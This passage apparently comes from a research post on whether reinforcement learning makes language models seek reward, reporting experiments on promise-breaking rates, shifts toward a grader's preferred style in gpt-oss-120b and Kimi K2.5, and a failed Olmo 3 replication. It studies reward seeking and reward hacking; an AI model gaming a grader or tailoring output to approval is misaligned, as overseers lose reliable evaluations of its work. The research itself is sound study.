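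This experiment also shows that the loss is a poor guide to behavior. The researchers trained both copies on the documents with the ordinary next-token loss. The two sets of documents made opposite claims about the same parties, so they were probably about equally hard to predict. Yet the late checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking differed by 78 percentage points between the two sets. Next-token training gave the model its beliefs, and the earlier reinforcement learning seems to have determined how strongly the model acted on them.

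The test can't show why a model seeks reward, because a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal would both follow the grader. But the test does distinguish models with different training histories. The original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to hack rewards shifted by 86. The corresponding shifts for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15 points.

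Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such change. Olmo 3 may have had less reinforcement learning or less varied tasks, which would fit the toy model's prediction, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to identify the cause.
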